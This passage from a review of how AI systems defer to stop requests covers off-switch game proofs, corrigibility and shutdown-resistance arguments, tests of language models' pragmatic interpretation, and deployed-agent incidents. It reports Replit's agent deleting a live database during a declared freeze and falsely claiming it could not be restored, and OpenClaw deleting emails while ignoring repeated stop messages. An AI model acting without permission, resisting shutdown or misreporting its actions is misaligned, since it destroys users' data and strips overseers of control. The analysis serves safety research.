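The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, the person still stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the highest the pair can reach without talking. An assistant that maximises the shared payoff will therefore sometimes act without permission, even though the person makes no mistakes. One time in four, it runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the person would have stopped if they had known the code was legacy.

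In this arrangement, a person who understands the assistant's policy can tell from the question that the code is modern. If the assistant could say which type of code it has, the person could make every decision correctly and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can report everything it has observed does no worse by always waiting.

Giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant's best policy is to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person has less control. Garber and colleagues also prove that letting the assistant send a few more messages can make it wait less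 often. They leave open how often such cases would arise outside constructed examples.

### People who can't rank the options

The original game doesn't explain how the assistant formed its belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the person compares pairs of options, such as two risotto recipes, and the assistant estimates the person's utility from the answers. The paper proves that an assistant with no uncertainty about what people want never defers to people who make mistakes. If sending messages has a cost, such an assistant won't defer even to someone who makes no mistakes.

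They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three others tracked their uncertainty with varying accuracy and made similar decisions to one another. This partly answers Neth's point about computation, since rough updating may be good enough to preserve a reason to defer. It doesn't restore the guarantee, however.

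People can give inconsistent answers without making a mistake. Suppose Alice cares about both the location and the price of a hotel but has no fixed way to trade one against the other. If she has to answer yes or no to a hotel that is well located but expensive, she may approve it on Monday and reject it on Tuesday. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a rational person who has to choose in this way looks error-prone to the assistant. By the earlier calculation, the assistant would then give less weight to her stop requests, although she has done nothing wrong. They propose letting people say that they can't compare two options. They point out that developers usually don't allow this answer when they collect human preferences to train language models.

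Benavoli and colleagues also argue, in reply to critics such as Neth, that people have no reason to lie to an assistant that shares their goals. This reply doesn't cover self-deception or misheard words, which Neth also mentions, although Benavoli and colleagues' model does include random mistakes. They accept that Garber and colleagues' result undermines their own guarantees, and leave that problem for future work.

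### Making a stop request binding

A designer could instead require the assistant to comply regardless of what it infers. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, sets out conditions for this that don't depend on what the system believes about anyone's preferences. According to Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

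It is hard to write a reward function that makes a robot obey a request to shut down. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares and colleagues achieved was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Benavoli and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. They treat shutdown as an "emergency stop" whose value does not depend on the task. An assistant that always prefers to be on has a reason to prevent shutdown, and one that always prefers to be off has a reason to cause it. The assistant's preference therefore has to depend on what the person has asked for.

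One way to get an assistant to obey a shutdown instruction is to give it a bonus for doing so. But if the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth up to 30, four tasks could outweigh it. With an infinite bonus, the assistant couldn't tell good work from bad, because adding 3 or 30 points to infinity gives the same total. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a lexicographic ranking, in which the assistant first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of useful work can then justify ignoring a stop request, and the error thresholds no longer matter.

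The assistant will also obey mistaken requests, and how much this matters depends on whether its confidence is justified. Consider again an assistant with the beliefs in the last row of the first table, and an Alice who is wrong 5% of the time. If those beliefs are right, making her answer final lowers the average payoff from 40 to 38.45. If her preferences are instead those in the first row, it raises the average from 10 to 16.7. Making her answer final is worthwhile if there is more than a 19% chance that the assistant's confidence is misplaced. The designer has to estimate that chance, because the assistant's beliefs already include its doubts.

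Strict priority also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that an assistant whose top rule was "do not kill" might refuse to drive anywhere, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Similarly, if missing a stop request counted as a violation, a household robot might refuse to vacuum because the noise could drown out someone's voice. Benavoli and colleagues argue that shutdown is easier to handle than most moral rules because the instruction is fairly clear and people can prepare for the consequences. For example, a qualified pilot can take over when an autopilot shuts down.

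An instruction to shut down may be less clear in ordinary language. If an assistant must obey "stop" but can decide what the word covers, it can comply with the rule and still interpret the request too narrowly. A designer could reduce this risk by reserving a special button or phrase for a full shutdown, or by having the assistant pause everything until the person explains.

Benavoli and colleagues show that an assistant may fail to learn the rule from examples of people's preferences, particularly if the examples don't record whether anyone had asked for a shutdown. They suggest building the rule in, but leave open how to do so.

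### How strong a reason a stop request gives

Thorstad argues that researchers have not shown that it is hard to build capable agents that would shut down on request before causing a catastrophe. One of his targets is a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects better results if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to keep it unpressed. Thorstad replies that a request can change preferences. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, he argues, an urgent request to shut down should make many agents want to stop, because it is a credible sign that carrying on could be disastrous.

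The hotel calculation supports this up to a point. If the assistant in the last row gives a probability of one in a thousand to a disaster worth −10,000 points, the error rate above which it prefers to act rises from 1.2% to about 21%. An assistant therefore gives much more weight to a stop request if it takes the possibility of disaster seriously, but no request can have this effect if the assistant's model leaves that possibility out. Thorstad says that his opponents would have to assume an agent badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. The proofs suggest that, for ordinary harms at least, a modest error in an otherwise helpful agent could be enough.

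Thorstad also warns that attempts to solve the problem can carry a "safety tax" by making systems less useful. He discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between shorter and longer runs of a coin-collecting game. These agents choose short and long runs about equally often, even when a longer run would let them collect far more coins. Benavoli and colleagues' rule doesn't have this drawback in the same way, because it leaves the assistant free to pursue its task until someone asks it to stop.

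None of these results predicts how current products behave. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's AI systems obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The off-switch game is easier to defend as an analytical tool, which is how Hadfield-Menell described assistance games in general. It shows that deference depends on uncertainty and on people's answers being informative, and it helps researchers find the assumptions that matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma and list the effects of misspecification as a question for future work.

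If someone did build an assistant that solved such a game, its margin of safety might be small. A small error in its model of people could give it a slightly wrong reward function, and the same error could make it discount the request that would have corrected it. It is unclear how often small errors would have terrible results. For example, people provide enormous evidence that they don't want to be killed, and an assistant would have to misread nearly all of it to conclude otherwise. People provide far less evidence of most of their preferences, so an assistant could more easily be wrong about them and still be confident enough to carry on after hearing "stop".

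## Controlled tests of language models as interpreters of instructions

The assistants in the proofs had an explicit model of the person, so a designer could look up the probability they assigned to Alice saying "stop" about a good hotel. A language model has no such explicit model. Developers train it to predict human text, then adjust it using feedback on its answers. This gives it habits of interpretation, which researchers have to infer from its behaviour.

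Training can make a model more or less likely to take "some" to suggest "not all". Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested versions of the same models saved at different stages of training, without letting them reason first. An early version of OLMo-3, an open model, made this inference in 76% of test items. The share fell to 40% after its developers trained it on written-out reasoning, and it was 32% in the final version. In Tülu-3, another open model, the share fell from 46% to 14% when developers trained it on comparisons between answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 41% to 86% after training on another model's reasoning. Developers therefore can't assume that further training makes a model interpret words more as people do.

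### Whether models draw the implicatures people draw

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 271 implicatures. In one, Bo asks whether Aya needs help, and Aya says "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Models had to say whether the implied statement, that Bo could help by buying drinks, was true or false. For comparison, 90 people rated how likely such statements were.

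| Where the implicature came from | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" in recorded phone conversations | 100% | 100% |
| Newspaper articles | 90% | 94% |
| Short dialogues from earlier tests | 91% | 81% |
| Other remarks in recorded phone conversations | 78% | 60% |

The perfect score on the "some" items is weak evidence of pragmatic inference. When the researchers removed the speaker's sentence and asked only about the implied statement, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got all of these items right. A statement such as "Not all places nail them for tax" is plausible regardless of what the speaker said, so a model can reach the right answer from its prior alone.

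The researchers then added a remark that cancelled the implicature. For example, after mentioning the drinks, Aya adds that somebody must have bought them by now. To pass, a model had to draw the original implicature and then become less confident in it. People did this 90% of the time in the short dialogues and 72% of the time in the natural conversations. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning switched on, scored 76% and 40%. An assistant with this weakness might buy the drinks after Aya had hinted that someone already had.

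Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. In the natural conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its belief after 96% of irrelevant remarks but updated correctly after only 32% of remarks that should have strengthened it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model's probability only had to stay on the same side of 50% to count as keeping a belief, but had to rise after a strengthening remark. The researchers estimated this probability from ten answers, so GPT-5.4 could not pass if it had already answered "true" all ten times.

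### What reasoning does to "some" and "or"

Many models can now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Kou and colleagues used this setting to change only the amount of thinking while keeping the interpreter the same, which would be impossible with people. They told a model that a speaker had said "Some boys play" and asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play".

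Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer 39% of the time with reasoning off and 1% with reasoning on. Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models interpret "some", "or" or both significantly more literally. GPT-5 gave the pragmatic reading of "some" 21 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort.

The researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and made it answer, to see when the change happened. The share of pragmatic answers rose from 36% with no reasoning to 52% after 128 tokens (short pieces of text), then fell to 1% by the end of the reasoning. In about two thirds of its chains of reasoning about "some", the model gave the pragmatic answer at an early cutoff and the literal one at the end. The model seems to infer the implicature and then reject it when it checks what strictly follows from the words.

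The same reasoning improved inferences that depend on context. Qwen3-8B became 17.5 points more accurate on one set of indirect answers and 10.7 points more accurate on figurative language. So a user who turns reasoning on may get an assistant that understands hints better but interprets "some" more literally.

A more literal reading isn't always worse. When people spoke loosely in the drafts example, the right answer lay between the literal listener's and the RSA listener's. Kou and colleagues accept both readings of "some" as legitimate, and measured which one a model's answers followed without treating either as correct in general.

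The wording of the test also matters. With yes-or-no questions, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of pragmatic readings of "some" by 21 points. When the model instead had three options for how the two sentences were related, reasoning lowered that share by 5 points. Reasoning also made DeepSeek-V4 more pragmatic in the yes-or-no version. Finding out how a particular assistant reads "delete some" would require testing that assistant with the reasoning setting its users will have.

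### Using RSA to find the faulty part

RSA divides interpretation into a prior, a speaker model and a step that combines them. Researchers can test a language model on each part separately and see which parts differ from people's.

*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models from 2024 on exaggerated prices, such as the $1,000 kettle. Asked what an item had really cost after its buyer named a price, the models tended to take the price literally, and their answers correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. Yet their estimates of what kettles, watches and laptops cost, and of when a buyer would find the price too high, were roughly right. When the researchers put those estimates into an RSA model, its interpretations correlated with people's at over 0.9. The language models therefore had the right prior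 but didn't use it properly.

When the researchers also replaced RSA's speaker with the models' own estimates of what a buyer would say, the correlation fell to between 0.76 and 0.80. This suggests that the models estimated how people talk less accurately than they estimated prices. The comparison with direct questioning slightly favors RSA, because the researchers tuned two of its parameters to people's answers. Reminding the models to think about normal prices helped them more than a prompt that also walked them through speakers' goals.

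A language model can match people's answers on average and still misinterpret particular sentences. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi, 2024) compared older models with 302 people on 100 versions of the "blue" reference game. Some ways of averaging the models' scores matched people's overall choices, but the scores did not predict how people's answers varied from one version to the next. A user's instruction is a single item, so a good average match gives only limited assurance that a model will interpret it as people would.

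RSA can also improve what a model says. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold. For a target of 70, one person's clue was "early winter", and listeners guessed 76 on average. In the RSA version, a model proposed 32 clues and favoured those it would place near the target when acting as a listener. The table shows how far guesses fell from the target, so lower is better.

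| Who wrote the clue | Qwen3 32B guessing | People guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3 32B with RSA | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning step by step | 12.3 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning step by step, with RSA | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| People | 9.9 | 9.0 |

RSA helped with both kinds of listener. But Qwen3's best clues scored higher than people's when Qwen3 judged them and lower when people did. The model had chosen words that suited a listener like itself. An assistant that checks its own messages by acting as the listener could rate a confirmation such as "archiving the rest" as clear when users would misunderstand it.

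### Models whose listeners ignore their speakers

In RSA, the listener draws conclusions by reasoning about the speaker. *Assertion and Belief* tests whether 12 language models' conclusions are consistent with their reasoning about the speaker, using sentences of the form "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could be true, since people are often wrong about the weather, but it would be very odd to assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to this puzzle in 1942.

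The models detected both the oddness and its absence when the context removed it. For example, such a sentence is no longer odd if a pupil called Robin reads the first half from a worksheet and adds the second half as a comment. When the first half was read aloud, models were 53 points more likely to answer that the sentence made sense if they could reason first, and 40 points more likely if they couldn't.

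The researchers then described 12 situations Robin might be in and asked each model two sets of questions. As a speaker, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. As a listener, it was given the odd sentence and rated how likely Robin was to be in each situation. If its listener ratings follow from its speaker ratings, the model should accept exactly the situations in which it rated Robin likely to say the sentence.

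Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still feels that it will break. Most of the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe. But when they were given the sentence "It's safe, but I don't believe that", many of the same models judged that she would likely say it in this situation, although they had just ruled that out. The models' predictions of what a speaker would say matched their interpretations in every situation for only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

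Reasoning made the mismatch worse. Without reasoning, the models in each family wrongly accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that their own speakers had ruled out, compared with between 27% and 58% with reasoning. Their written reasoning often cited a known rule about such sentences, and some families mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. This fits the other results, although written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer.

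People don't always interpret words the way their own word choices would predict either, as the blue boot example showed. Designers can't check how an assistant will interpret users by asking it what users would say, so they have to test both abilities.

### Whether models expect people to be rational

A model that overestimates how consistently people choose will infer too much from each choice. Suppose someone chooses between two hotels, one of which is worth 1 point more to them. With a rationality parameter of 1, they pick the better hotel 73% of the time, so an assistant that started with even odds should be 73% sure that they prefer the one they picked. If the assistant assumes a parameter of 3, it will be 95% sure.

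Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of a larger prize. The benchmark for rational choice was the gamble with the higher average payout. People's choices correlated with that benchmark at 0.48, while GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices correlated with it at 0.94 when the model reasoned step by step. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to people's real choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

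The assumption wasn't useless, though. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with real choices at 0.61, which is better than the benchmark did.

In the second experiment, models saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. Both rankings were close to a rational model's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish between matching how people behave and matching how people expect others to behave.

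However, a ranking shows only which choices the language models treated as stronger evidence. It doesn't show how sure they became, which is what would matter to a user who might get the wrong hotel booking. The rational model in this experiment also allowed for some randomness in people's choices. For both reasons, the gamble results are better evidence that the language models overestimated how rational people are.

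Later studies suggest the same thing, but less directly. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) had models play games in which everyone picks a number and whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds, players who expect others to think further ahead should guess lower. Most of the models guessed lower than people do. According to HSE University, whose researchers led the study, the five models included ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A low guess suggests that a model predicted sophisticated opponents, but it might also come from a textbook discussion of the game. The models failed to find the best strategy in the two-player version, so their reasoning was flawed even apart from any overestimate of their opponents.

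Other research measures how rationally models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning makes their decisions more consistent and closer to maximising value. This could affect users when a model chooses on their behalf, but it doesn't show what models assume about users.

### Knowing what the user wants and doing it

The implicature tests measure understanding, but a model can understand what a user wants and still do something else, as the greedy guest did with Anna's pie. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested understanding and behavior separately. They told a model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some gold rings". In a separate multiple-choice question, they asked the model whether the user wanted one ring or more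 than one.

Every large model answered that the user wanted more than one. But Llama 3.1 70B gave away a single item in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did much the same. Both still gave one when they had 10,000, and the item's price made no difference. Other models, including several trained to reason at length, usually gave more than one. A test of understanding alone would have given nearly all of them the same score.

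The researchers gave the model the selfish goal, so the experiment doesn't show that models look for loopholes unprompted. Giving one ring also satisfies both of the model's instructions, at least literally. Choi and colleagues call this exploiting a loophole, but one could also call it an attempt to obey two people who want different things. The multiple-choice question rules out a misunderstanding, but it doesn't show which description is better.

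An instruction to stop can create the same conflict. Suppose a developer tells a model to finish ten problems, and a user says "stop" after the third. If the model carries on, it may have thought "stop" applied only to the third problem, or it may have understood the user but given the developer's instruction priority. It may also be resisting in a stronger sense, by continuing even though it recognises that the user's instruction comes first. An experimenter can separate these explanations by asking the model what the user meant, then rewording the user's instruction so that it covers all the remaining work and explicitly overrides the developer's. If the model then stops, unclear wording or priority was probably the cause. If it still carries on, those explanations are much less likely.

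### What guessing costs

Underspecified requests often leave choices to the model. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models a choice between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the expensive version when the prompt suggested a treat as when it suggested a practical purchase. When the prompt said only something like "I need a chef's knife", with no hint about price, the models' choices were much closer to those they made for a treat, so they often picked the expensive version.

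The models had to pick one of the two products, so they couldn't ask about the budget. The other tests also required an answer, and Kou and colleagues left out replies that didn't commit to one. Such tests show which guess a model makes, but not whether it would have asked first.

Whether an assistant should ask what the user meant depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the obvious reading of "email Sam about the delay on Friday" is right 80% of the time, and answering a question loses the user 1 point. If a wrong email loses them 10 points, guessing loses 2 on average, so asking is better. If a wrong email loses only 3, guessing loses 0.6 on average and is the better choice. Following the words literally doesn't help here, because both readings are literal. It can help with "delete some", where an assistant could delete one draft and wait. If the person wanted more deleted,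 they lose only the time it takes to say so.

An overconfident assistant will ask too rarely. If it is 95% sure of the obvious reading of the email, it expects guessing to lose only 0.5 points on average, even when a mistake loses 10. Some evidence suggests that models are overconfident in this way. In the party game, the strongest models' average guesses were close to people's, but their guesses covered a much narrower range than those of the 40 people who saw each clue. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people's ratings of ability averaged 2.1 after sentences with "even" and 4.3 after sentences with "only", while a language model's averages were further apart, at 1.4 and 5.0.

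Part of that difference may be disagreement between people who could each be sure of their own answer. But an assistant that doesn't yet know its user has to allow for the whole range of answers. If "early winter" means 60 to one person and 85 to another, an assistant that is certain it means 75 will be wrong about both and have no reason to ask.

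## How deployed assistants handle instructions, interruptions and requests to stop

In most laboratory tests, a model makes one guess about what a person means. In real use, people can interrupt an assistant, and the assistant can ask a question before it acts. The fullest records of these exchanges come from coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files for a user.

### How often people interrupt a coding agent

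The main source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's own product, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. It measures behaviour by the turn, which starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

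People who had used Claude Code for about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without their approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. So experienced users don't seem to have interrupted more because they trusted the agent less.

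Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. But it notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how people supervise them. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people changing a default setting they found tedious.

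In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the model has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

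All of this comes from one company's customers, nearly all of them doing software work, where people can test the result and undo most mistakes. People supervising agents in legal or medical work may find errors harder to spot.

### What an interruption or an approval reveals

An assistant that learns from interruptions has to account for why people interrupt. Anthropic used Claude to group 500,000 interruptions by reason. The last column of the table is an interpretation added to the study's results.

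| Why the user interrupted | Share | Does it suggest the agent's work was wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Often |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Sometimes |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | No |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No, the goal changed |
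| Other reasons | 32% | Unknown |

So at least 19% of interruptions were not complaints about the work. An agent that treated every interruption as a sign that its last action was bad would learn false preferences from these interruptions. For example, it might conclude that a user who likes to run the final tests personally doesn't want tests. But whatever the reason for the interruption, the user wanted the agent to stop, as with Alice and the hotel booking.

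The labels could also be wrong, because Claude judged from the transcript why each person interrupted, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. If Claude misread what a user wanted during the session, it could misread the transcript in the same way and put the interruption in the wrong group. Misunderstandings that the user never noticed don't appear in the table.

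Approvals are also hard to interpret, because users may give them out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high rate is reasonable. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

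The approval rate alone can't distinguish users who read each request from users who click without reading. Suppose that users don't want 4% of the actions an agent proposes. An attentive user who approves every wanted action and refuses three quarters of the unwanted ones will approve 97% overall. So will a user who doesn't read the requests and refuses 3% of them at random. After the first user approves an action, the chance that it is unwanted falls from 4% to about 1%, but after the second user approves one, the chance is still 4%. Refusals differ even more, since the first user refuses only unwanted actions, while 96% of the second user's refusals are of wanted ones.

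Auto mode, which spares users most of these approval requests, is now the default on most of Anthropic's plans, and the company says it matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The February figures on approval therefore describe an earlier version of the product. Auto mode also removes a source of evidence about what users want, because they can't refuse requests they don't see. They can still interrupt, but their silence is stronger evidence of approval during a 45-second turn than during a 45-minute one, when they may not be watching.

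Anthropic argues from its data that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, and that being in a position to intervene is what matters. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, although its figures on approval do support the claim that approving every action shouldn't be required. The claim about intervention assumes that the agent stops when someone intervenes.

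### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". By the agent's own account, quoted in SFist (2025), it also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

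The press reports describe the freeze but don't reproduce the message in which Lemkin ordered it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's widely repeated remark that he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". The remark follows a description of a different problem, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had made up, so "this" may not refer to the deletion.

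When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty, had run commands without authorisation, and had violated his instructions. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain its behaviour produces a plausible account whether or not it matches what happened. Lemkin's question, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, already stated that the agent had acted "without permission during a code and action freeze", so the agent could have admitted that much just by agreeing with him. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, and he then restored it.

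If the empty queries made the database look empty, the agent may have judged that a command that wiped it would do no harm. Or it may have taken the freeze to cover edits to code but not commands to the database, though the word "action" counts against this. It may also have lost track of the instruction, or remembered it but given more weight to finishing the task. We can't tell from the published record which explanation is right.

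Two days after reporting the deletion, Lemkin tried again to impose a freeze. The Register quotes him complaining that the agent violated it within seconds, in their first exchange of the day. This makes a one-off accident less likely, but it doesn't show whether the agent lost the instruction or ignored it, because the agent may have started the day without the earlier conversation.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". The company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data, and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Nobody has explained the failure, but separating the databases is a sensible fix because it protects the live one whether the agent misunderstood the freeze, forgot it or overrode it. For the same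 reason, we couldn't infer the cause from the fix's success.

### OpenClaw and the inbox

The user's wording is better documented in the second case. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through messaging apps. In February 2026, she asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails anyway.

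Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes the screenshot Yue posted. At 6:00 pm, she asked what was going on. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except emails on a list to keep. Another note was about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

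Yue thinks this happened because the agent lost her original instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, a process called compaction. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary apparently left out the condition that the agent should wait. If she is right, the agent failed because it no longer had the full instruction, not because it misread it.

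This accounts for the first deletion but not for the next three minutes. "Stop don't do anything" arrived while the agent was working, so an earlier summary can't have removed it. The software may have held new messages back until the agent finished its current run, so that the model didn't see them in time. Or the model may have seen them and read them too narrowly. An agent that took "Do not do that" to refer to a single command might try a different method of clearing the inbox, like the assistant in the 100-round off-switch game that proposed its second action. The later messages are hard to read that way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the account to Yue throughout. Saying more would require a log showing when each message reached the model.

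Either way, Yue did what experienced users of Claude Code do. She watched the agent, noticed the problem within minutes and intervened, but it kept going. Her messages also show how people phrase a stop request when alarmed. The first was a question, and the second left the agent to work out what "that" meant. An experimenter writing test prompts would probably have started with something clearer.

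Neither case shows how often agents ignore a request to stop. People post about an agent that wiped a database but rarely about one that waited as instructed, so there is no count of the times agents obeyed. Anthropic's figures cover interruptions but not how often the agent carried on afterwards. Unlike the flight-booking and mushroom experiments, neither the cases nor the figures include a record of what the person wanted before they spoke. Yue and Lemkin made it clear that they didn't want the deletions, but with less dramatic mistakes a researcher usually has only the words to go on. Willison quotes an OpenClaw agent that had moved its user up a gym's waiting list by cancelling another person's reservation. The quotation doesn't include what the user had asked for, so a reader can't tell whether the agent went beyond the request or followed it.

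### What companies' written rules require

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules mostly call for models to look for the intention behind an ordinary instruction, but they are stricter about shutdown.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example close to the downloads folder discussed earlier. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the Spec says, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions "as appropriate". In a separate explanation of the document, OpenAI says that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. An agent following this advice might sort the desktop into folders without asking but check before deleting anything. However,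 an overconfident model may not notice that deletion depends on an assumption. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, reports that the advice to state assumptions and ask questions was only a "guideline" in an earlier version, so other instructions could easily override it.

The Model Spec resolves conflicts between instructions with a "chain of command" that ranks OpenAI above developers and developers above users. A user's "stop" therefore has the authority of a user instruction, regardless of how strongly it suggests that the work is going badly. This makes it closer to a rule than to evidence, but a developer's instruction can outrank it, as in the earlier example of the ten problems. The Spec also bars models from adopting a goal of avoiding shutdown.

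Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, criticises the document's treatment of consciousness, but quotes its statement that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret ordinary requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

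Claude's constitution treats shutdown differently. Claude may object to being corrected or shut down, but it should not undermine people's ability to do either. Under the constitution, this priority should not depend on Claude doubting its own judgment, whereas the assistant in the off-switch game defers only because it has such doubts. The document can't show whether training produces deference that holds without them.

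Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, comes closest to a plain rule. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reports in *微软开始强调“人类控制权* (2026) that people must be able to interrupt, shut down or correct a model at any time, and the model may not resist or evade this. The model also may not widen the goals of its task, which limits how far it can act on a guess about someone's purpose. This limit might count against the helper who served the pie after Anna cancelled. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that models may not hide their reasoning, which would help investigators in cases like Lemkin's.

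Nobody can yet judge how well Microsoft's rules work, because Microsoft AI released them as a draft for public consultation. The 37-page document is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

Compaction can remove an instruction like Yue's, but not a rule that a model learned in training, because the rule isn't stored in the conversation. But the rule can only apply to messages that reach the model, and if the software held Yue's messages back, no rule about shutdown would have helped. She needed a stop command that the software itself carried out. The model also has to recognise a message as a request to stop, which is easier with "STOP OPENCLAW" than with "Do not do that".
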